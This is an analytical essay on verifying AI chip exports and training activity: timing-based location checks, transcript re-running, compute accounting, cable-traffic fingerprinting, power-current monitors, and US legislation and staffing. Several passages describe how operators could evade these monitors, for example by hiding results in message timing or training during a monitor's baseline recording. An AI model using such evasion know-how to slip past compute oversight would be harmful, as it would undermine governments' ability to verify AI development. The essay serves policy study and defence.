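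Identifying a chip's country is harder near borders. Qingdao, in China, is about 600 kilometres from Seoul, so under the strict test a landmark in Seoul would need a reply within 4 milliseconds to rule out Qingdao. The landmark therefore has to be close to the chips it checks. The method locates a chip to within 10 to 1,000 kilometres, depending on the calculation and the number of landmarks, which is often precise enough to identify the country but not the building.

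The cost is small for an industry of this size. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) puts it at less than $1 million to develop the firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run the landmarks. According to AI Frontiers, fewer than 500 landmarks could cover the world with good accuracy.

Location verification has also advanced further than most of the other problems. Developers demonstrated a rudimentary version on Nvidia's H100. In December 2025, Nvidia was testing software that estimated a chip's country or region from the delay in its communication with Nvidia's servers (Evertiq, *Nvidia pilots chip-tracking software amid rising smuggling concerns*, 2025). The software was for Blackwell, the generation after the H100, and needed no change to the chip. In May 2026, Nvidia released a free monitoring service called Fleet Intelligence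 (Converge Digest, *NVIDIA’s New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform*, 2026). On 30 November, Nvidia announced that "neoclouds" (newer companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States would have to use the service (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026).

The service covered more than 100,000 chips by then, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). That is a real deployment, but Colossus alone had about twice as many chips in March 2025. Nvidia also runs the servers that take the measurements, so a government that relies on them has to trust the company that sold the chips. The method works only when a chip is switched on and connected, so it cannot detect a chip diverted from a ship or a warehouse, as Avellar and Grunewald note.

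An attacker who extracts the secret key from the chip could also have another device answer in the chip's place. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose recognising a chip by physical differences in its hardware instead of by a key. Their prototype re-identified up to 100% of chips, though only in small tests.

Inspections are not fully reliable either. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, the scheme used dummy servers with copied labels and serial numbers in place of machines already sent to China, and one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. Avellar and Grunewald suggest a cheaper check that needs no new technology. Officials would pick serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours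 to send those chips to a nearby US embassy or consulate. They recommend combining such methods, using timing for continuous checks and inspections for suspicious cases.

Critics compare location checks to the Clipper Chip, a US proposal of the 1990s that would have given the government a way into encrypted communications. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress replied in AI Frontiers that timing a chip's response reveals nothing about what the customer is doing with the chip. His answer is fair for the timing alone, but it covers less of a service like Fleet Intelligence, which also collects data about the condition of the machines.

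The history of this problem only partly supports Heim's argument. Specialists had to work out why GPS was unsuitable and how an attacker might cheat. But James Petrie, a former firmware engineer at Intel, said in 2025 that he didn't think the update would be much work for Nvidia. If he was right, Nvidia already had the engineers but lacked a reason to assign them to the update.

### Checking what the chips calculated

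A chip can be exactly where its owner says and still be training a forbidden model. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check, which Reuel and colleagues summarise. It uses hashes, short codes computed from a file that change completely if the file changes at all. In outline:

1. During training, the developer regularly takes a snapshot of the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and records a hash of each one.
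2. The developer also keeps a transcript of the run, including the data and settings between snapshots.
3. A verifier picks a segment of the run and takes the snapshot from its start to a neutral cluster of computers that both sides trust.
4. The cluster checks the snapshot against its hash, repeats the training for that segment, and compares the result with the next snapshot.

The verifier can re-run a random sample of segments instead of the whole run. If 5% of the segments in a long transcript were false, re-running 60 randomly chosen segments would expose at least one false one about 95% of the time, since 1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 0.95.

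The fourth step is difficult in practice. Training involves randomness, so two clusters may produce slightly different weights even with the same data. Their hashes would then be completely different, so the verifier has to compare the weights themselves and decide how much difference to tolerate. If the verifier tolerates too much, a cheat could hide something. Reuel and colleagues list two other unsolved problems: building a cluster that rivals would trust, and authenticating transcripts efficiently enough for the largest models.

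A valid transcript also leaves Heim's other question open, because it shows what a developer trained but not what else the chips did. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) addresses this with "compute accounting". A data centre keeps a register of its chips' activities, lets a verifier check it, and shows that too few chip-hours are unaccounted for to allow a violation. Ten thousand chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the verifier can account for 7 million, the remaining 200,000 equal about 280 chips running all month. Whether that is safe depends on what 280 chips can train, so the permitted remainder would have to shrink as training became more efficient.

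The register needs trustworthy measurements. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) proposes meters inside the chip that count clock cycles or another sign of activity. But a rival government may not trust a meter in a chip controlled by the chip's owner, and the owner may not trust a meter supplied by the rival.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) aims to avoid that dispute by monitoring the cables that connect a cluster to the outside world. Simple optical splitters copy the light passing through them, and the system records hashes of the traffic. An auditor can later challenge the operator to send the original data to a private facility, which checks it against the hashes and the rules. An operator might hide results in the timing of messages or in unused parts of their format, so the design adds a gateway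 that removes those hiding places. The goal is to stop anyone from getting the results of a secret job out of the cluster.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* presents a design for a device, and its developers expect a demonstration model to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. That estimate suggests that a handful of suitable people could make a difference here. The paper does not cover chips that the operator never declared, and it does not try to settle which jobs a treaty should allow.

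An experiment from November 2026 needed no access to the data. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used a Rogowski coil, a loop that fits around a cable and measures the current in it. He recorded 23.4 hours of a GPU's supply current while the GPU was idle, training a model or running one. The test treated training as forbidden and the other two activities as allowed.

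Kimpson fitted a statistical model to the permitted activities alone, so it would flag anything that looked different. With this "one-class" approach, the inspector doesn't need examples of every forbidden job. He then tried five ways an operator might disguise training. The model flagged at least 99.9% of the short stretches of recording that contained training, including the disguised ones. When he used it as a continuous monitor, it caught all 188 episodes in which training alternated with permitted work, with a median delay of 3 seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

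These are strong results for such a simple sensor, but a data centre would be a harder test. If a thousand sensors each raised a false alarm every 8.8 hours, inspectors would receive more than a hundred an hour. That rate is based on a single false alarm, so the true rate could be much lower or higher. A determined operator might also find a disguise that was not among the five tested.

The greater weakness is in the recording used to fit the monitor's model. If the operator secretly trains a model while the inspector is recording the permitted work, the monitor learns to treat training as normal. Kimpson found that it could then miss hidden training without raising any alarm on permitted work. The inspector would have no sign that anything was wrong, so someone still has to supervise the first recording.

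Even a reliable monitor could be misused. Reuel and colleagues warn that some forms of workload verification could allow far-reaching monitoring and control of AI chips, and that a government could use hardware mechanisms to spy on people with legitimate purposes. They suggest designing the mechanisms to limit the regulator's powers, for example by letting owners volunteer evidence without giving anyone remote control. Sastry and colleagues would also exempt small-scale computing. Letting owners volunteer evidence protects them less if a country treats every refusal as a sign of guilt.

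### The remaining six problems

Kimpson's experiment is relevant to **workload classification**. It suggests that an inspector can tell training from other work if a sensor can reach the hardware. Cloud companies face a different version of the problem, because a customer can split one large job among several providers, and none of them sees its full size.

The problem of **chip and cluster specifications** had no lasting solution, as the repeated changes to the American chip threshold show. Developers were also learning to train a single model across distant data centres. As they get better at this, regulators can learn less from the size of any one cluster.

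Money is the main constraint on the **provision of compute**, but there are also engineering problems. Reuel and colleagues cite a finding that common machine learning software can lose more than 40% of its key functions when researchers move it to hardware it was not written for. A public computer with unfamiliar chips may therefore be less useful than its speed suggests.

Work on **enforcement of usage limits** has again focused on the connections between chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes an arrangement much like RAND's "fixed set" design, with chips in groups of 128. Each group's links to the outside could carry the text that a finished model produces but would be too slow for the much larger updates that chips exchange in training. According to the paper, this would probably need only minor changes to existing technology, but it was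 still a proposal.

Work on **hardware mechanisms for security** starts from a commercial product, Nvidia's H100 chip, which has a trusted execution environment. This protected part of the chip keeps a calculation private and can sign a statement about what it ran. When Reuel and colleagues revised their paper in 2025, most of these environments did not extend across the many chips of a cluster, and independent researchers had done little to test their security on AI accelerators.

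**Anti-tamper hardware** is the problem the guide assigns to hardware engineers alone. The usual approach is to seal a chip in an enclosure that shows damage, or that erases the chip's secrets when somebody breaks in. This is awkward for AI chips because their powerful cooling and very fast connections have to pass through the seal. The 2025 revision found little evidence that such protection works in practice. On-chip licences and the keys for location checks depend on this protection whenever the chip's owner is the one trying to cheat.

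## Which people and resources were missing in 2026

Until 2025, nobody had a deadline for building any of these mechanisms. Then American lawmakers and officials began writing some of them into law, and people at AI companies called for limits on the pace of AI development. All these plans need people to carry them out, but fewer of those people have to be chip engineers than Heim's list suggests.

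### What the new laws and proposals require

The U.S. Congress' *Chip Security Act* (2025) would require exporters to have some way of checking whether an advanced AI chip has gone to a forbidden country. The official record lists four Republicans and four Democrats as House sponsors. One of them, Bill Foster, is a physicist who has designed chips. He told Reuters in 2025 that the technology for tracking chips was readily available and that Nvidia's products already contained much of it.

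A House committee approved an amended version of the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to none in March 2026 (The Lobby News, *Chip Security Act*). In July, Chow (2026) reported a move to add the Act and two other measures aimed at China to the annual defence bill, which Congress always passes (*Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Senator Tim Scott approved the plan on 3 December, and was the last lawmaker whose approval it needed (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). The measures were not yet law.

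The March version sets this timetable for the Commerce Department:

1. Within a year of the Act becoming law, the department must require a "chip security mechanism" for exported chips, using techniques that are already feasible when the Act passes.
2. Within the same year, it must make exporters report any case in which the mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is still where it should be, including signs of tampering.
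3. Within two years, it must assess stronger mechanisms.
4. In the two years after that assessment, it may require exporters to adopt them.

In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) compared this version with the original, which allowed only 180 days for the first two steps and one year for the assessment, and required the department to take the fourth step. Rehman has no legal training but quotes the text of the bill in the comparison. If the Act became law in December 2026, exporters might not have to adopt the stronger mechanisms until December 2030.

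The demand for engineers depends on which mechanism the department chooses. If it accepted regular inspections or signed statements from the companies, the first step would need inspectors and lawyers but hardly any engineers. If it chose location checks by timed messages, chipmakers would have to write the firmware and somebody would have to run the servers. Specialists in chip security become essential only at the assessment. But even inspections need people who think about how owners could cheat. Rehman points out that the bill asks for "periodic" visits, which an owner could prepare for by moving chips, whereas nuclear inspectors also make random visits.

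The two other measures also raise technical questions. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales to China of chips comparable to Nvidia's Blackwell for at least 18 months, so somebody would again have to set a threshold. It would also give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips, so congressional offices would need someone who could assess a chip's specifications in that time. The MATCH Act would restrict the sale and servicing of chipmaking machines from ASML and the Japanese firm Tokyo Electron. Its drafters needed to know which machines a Chinese factory could not replace or repair by itself.

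Enforcement against smuggling created more work. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, was under investigation for supplying American AI computing power to Chinese customers. According to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other South-East Asian organisations to its Entity List on 23 November 2026. American companies need a licence to supply anyone on the list.

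A week earlier, the department had announced a rule on renting chips over the internet. Faisal (2026), in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*, reported that an overseas data centre now needs a licence to supply more than 12 million points of processing performance to companies headquartered in China. If points are counted as in the earlier chip rules, which give an H100 about 15,800, the limit is about 760 H100s. The calculation is easy once an official knows which chips a customer uses and who owns the customer. Finding that out is mostly a job for investigators and compliance staff, as it would have been under the scheme Heim and Egan proposed in 2023.

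Proposals to slow AI development would need a different kind of checking. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In November, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the government be able to block risky training. He also suggested that a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

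An inspector could not check that waiting period by measuring a chip's electricity supply. Kimpson's sensor can tell training a model from running one, but a model is running both when it writes research code and when it answers a customer. The inspector would need the company's internal records and enough experience of such companies to recognise research in those records. Amodei's plan includes evaluators inside the companies, who could do this.

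The pacing proposals are also relevant to chip exports. Rhodium Group argues that if advanced AI is dangerous enough to justify a speed limit, the United States can adopt one only if China slows down too. Anyone who agrees has a reason to want much stricter chip controls and more people to enforce them.

### Who is hiring, and for what

Posts that stay empty for months, or projects that stop because nobody can do the work, would be better evidence of a shortage of suitable people than a long list of tasks. Most of the available evidence is less direct. An advertised post shows only that an organisation has money and work to do, and a popular fellowship shows only that people want to enter the field.

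The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of bills for Congress, expects the Chip Security Act to require ten more full-time employees at the Bureau of Industry and Security (*H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act*, 2026). They would finish the regulations, process licence applications, find exporters who lack a licence, and write reports to Congress. Each would cost an average of $240,000 a year, for a total of $12 million from 2026 to 2031, and Congress would have to approve the money separately.

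None of that is chip engineering. The estimate also leaves out what chipmakers would spend on building the mechanisms, because the office does not treat the conditions of an export licence as a new obligation on companies. The estimate is therefore of little use for judging how many engineers the Act would need in total.

Ten people may not be enough if the checks are unreliable. If the rules covered only the roughly 100,000 chips that already use Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, and 1% of them failed a location check in a given month, the bureau would receive up to 1,000 reports, or 100 for each new employee. Many failures would be network faults, which exporters would have some time to resolve before reporting. Someone at the bureau would still have to tell a slow connection from a stolen chip, which would require technical knowledge that the cost estimate does not mention.

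GovAI grew rapidly in 2025, which suggests that research groups were not generally short of people or money, but little of that growth was in compute research. GovAI may have considered other subjects more important, or it may have found few applicants who knew about chips. Its staff numbers are consistent with both explanations.

The chip industry will probably compete for the same specialists. Martin reported that on 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced a team for national security and global intelligence, and said it was creating a post to lead tests of the security risks of its products, services and customers. A research institute or government office that wants someone with those skills now has to outbid Nvidia, one of the richest companies in the world.

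### How well the evidence supports each gap

The gap with the strongest evidence is in hardware for testing. Tee and Happel tried their fingerprinting method on small numbers of chips, and Kimpson's recordings came from a single GPU. According to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the Chip Security Act, the trade associations that oppose the Act say developers must first validate location checks "at a global deployment scale". The fund calls this a catch-22, because nobody can test a system worldwide before deploying it.

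Outside researchers could not come close to meeting that demand. A test cluster of 1,000 chips would cost $35 million at the price of the hardware in Colossus, about $35,000 a chip. That is about three times what GovAI spent in total in 2025. Renting is cheaper, but a cloud company is unlikely to let a customer replace the firmware or fit sensors to the power cables. A government laboratory or a chipmaker could remove much of this obstacle by lending machines, which would not require training anyone.

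There is also good evidence of too little **independent red-teaming**, in which specialists attack a system to find its weaknesses. Reuel and colleagues noted the lack of outside tests of the protected environments on AI chips, and Kimpson had to invent the disguises that his own monitor then caught. Nvidia's new team will test Nvidia's products, but a foreign government has little reason to rely on its results, even if they are honest and thorough. The evidence does not show whether this work is missing because of a lack of attackers, money, or permission to take expensive chips apart.

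The Chip Security Act shows why government needs **technical staff**. Under the act, officials would have to decide which techniques are feasible, with advice from companies that have a stake in the answer. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster later said that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him, "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) adds that they never put this in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for confirmation.

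Foster supports the bill, so his account is not neutral. But the Center for AI Safety Action Fund quotes Nvidia as calling software for location checks "technically feasible to develop", and the company has since decided to require many of its customers to use such software. A lawmaker who had never designed a chip would have found that conversation harder, and few members of Congress have designed one. The Act would also make the Commerce Department consult the Departments of Defense and Energy, which may have specialists to lend, so it is unclear how many the government lacks.

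People with **experience of frontier training clusters** are hard to recruit because they tend to work at AI companies. The 1,100 signatures on *Pacing the Frontier* suggest that many employees of these companies would like to see tools for slowing development, and some of them presumably know how large training runs work. But signing a letter is much easier than leaving a well-paid job, and confidentiality agreements may limit what they can tell a regulator even after they leave. Demand for people with this experience would rise sharply if Congress adopted something like Amodei's plan. Before then, a government could borrow them for a few months or give them legal protection to speak, either of which would be quicker than training new people.

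The case for more **chip security engineers** is strong in the long run and weaker for 2026. The stronger mechanisms depend on whether an owner could extract a chip's secret key, and only these engineers can work that out. They would also have to settle a dispute over safety. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025) reports Nvidia's argument that a switch for disabling chips remotely would give hackers a way in. Shao (2026), a law student at New York University, warns that the Chip Security Act's enforcement mechanisms could miss their security aims and harm the American chip industry.

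These are reasonable worries, though a location check is much less intrusive than a switch that disables the chip. An engineer outside the industry could examine an actual design and judge whether the danger is real. The bill would let the Commerce Department begin with inspections and leave the decision on stronger mechanisms for later. This could take four years, which is long enough for a student to complete an engineering degree.

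The evidence of a shortage is thinnest for **researchers outside the United States and Britain**. The need for them has plainly grown, but the evidence doesn't show how many there already are. The November rule requires a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, where the Commerce Department sees a higher risk of diversion. Researchers who know the local companies could help distinguish smugglers from ordinary customers. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive whose firm supplies Nvidia systems in Malaysia, told Martin that he supported additional safeguards but feared "vilifying an entire region". The MATCH Act would give partner countries 150 days to align their own controls, so officials in The Hague and Tokyo would need advice too.

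### Are people the main limit?

Events in 2026 give a good deal of support to the view that political will matters more. According to press reports summarised by Rhodium Group, the Commerce Department paused its Megaspeed inquiry after Nvidia's top lawyer contacted the Bureau of Industry and Security. It also delayed the Entity List decision for months, although the Treasury Secretary and others wanted it to act. After the reports came out, the department listed the company within weeks, without having to hire any engineers first.

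Congress has been slow for similar reasons. In 2025 Nvidia lobbied, with White House support, to keep an earlier chip measure out of the defence bill. One senator said the company spent $5 million on this. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, first signalled support for the 2026 measures on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

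Rhodium Group also used scenarios to estimate how US policy could affect the country's lead over China in computing power. If the United States took a more commercial approach to China, it would have at most seven times as much computing power in 2027 as Chinese companies could use. If it enforced its controls strictly and stopped licensing the H200, a chip one generation older than Blackwell, it would have twelve times as much. By 2030, the figures depend heavily on how many chips China can make for itself. The strict scenario also assumes that officials can stop smuggling and illegal rentals, which takes investigators and reliable checks, but the estimate does not cover how many people would be needed.

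A shortage of people may matter most just after the politics change, because a government that suddenly decides to act has to rely on the people and designs that already exist. The November rule took effect three days after the Commerce Department announced it, and data centres already above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to comply. Three months is too little time to train a specialist, which is a good reason to pay for some people and designs in advance.

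Others hold that the work **belongs in industry**. Nvidia knows its chips better than any outsider and can update their firmware. It has also started asking companies that rent out its chips for customer lists, and it inspects some sites after delivery. This view is largely right about building and running location checks. A think tank that hired ten firmware engineers could build a prototype but could not install it on everybody's chips.

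The weakness of the view is that Nvidia also decides when to act and how much to reveal. It announced the Fleet Intelligence requirement three days before its chief executive faced senators at a hearing on export controls. According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), Nvidia gave no date for the requirement to begin. The same article cites an estimate by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that such checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. A check that accurate can show that a chip is not in Shanghai, but it may not show whether the chip is in Singapore or in the Malaysian city across the strait. Officials need somebody on their own side who can work out what such a check proves.

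The newest question is whether AI systems will do the engineering. Rhodium Group notes that leading AI companies have used models for years to write code and make chips run more efficiently. A small group that once needed several programmers may now manage with one, which makes Heim's request for more software engineers less pressing than in 2023. Models may also help build devices such as the traffic monitor for AI clusters.

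But software was already one of the cheaper parts. Avellar and Grunewald put the cost of developing firmware for location checks at less than $1 million, so even free programming would save little. Researchers still have to get the chips, open them, and attach sensors to machines whose owners want to keep them running. Inspectors still have to visit data centres without warning. And if two rival governments agree to limit training, each will want its own experts to examine the monitoring equipment, especially if the other side's AI designed it.
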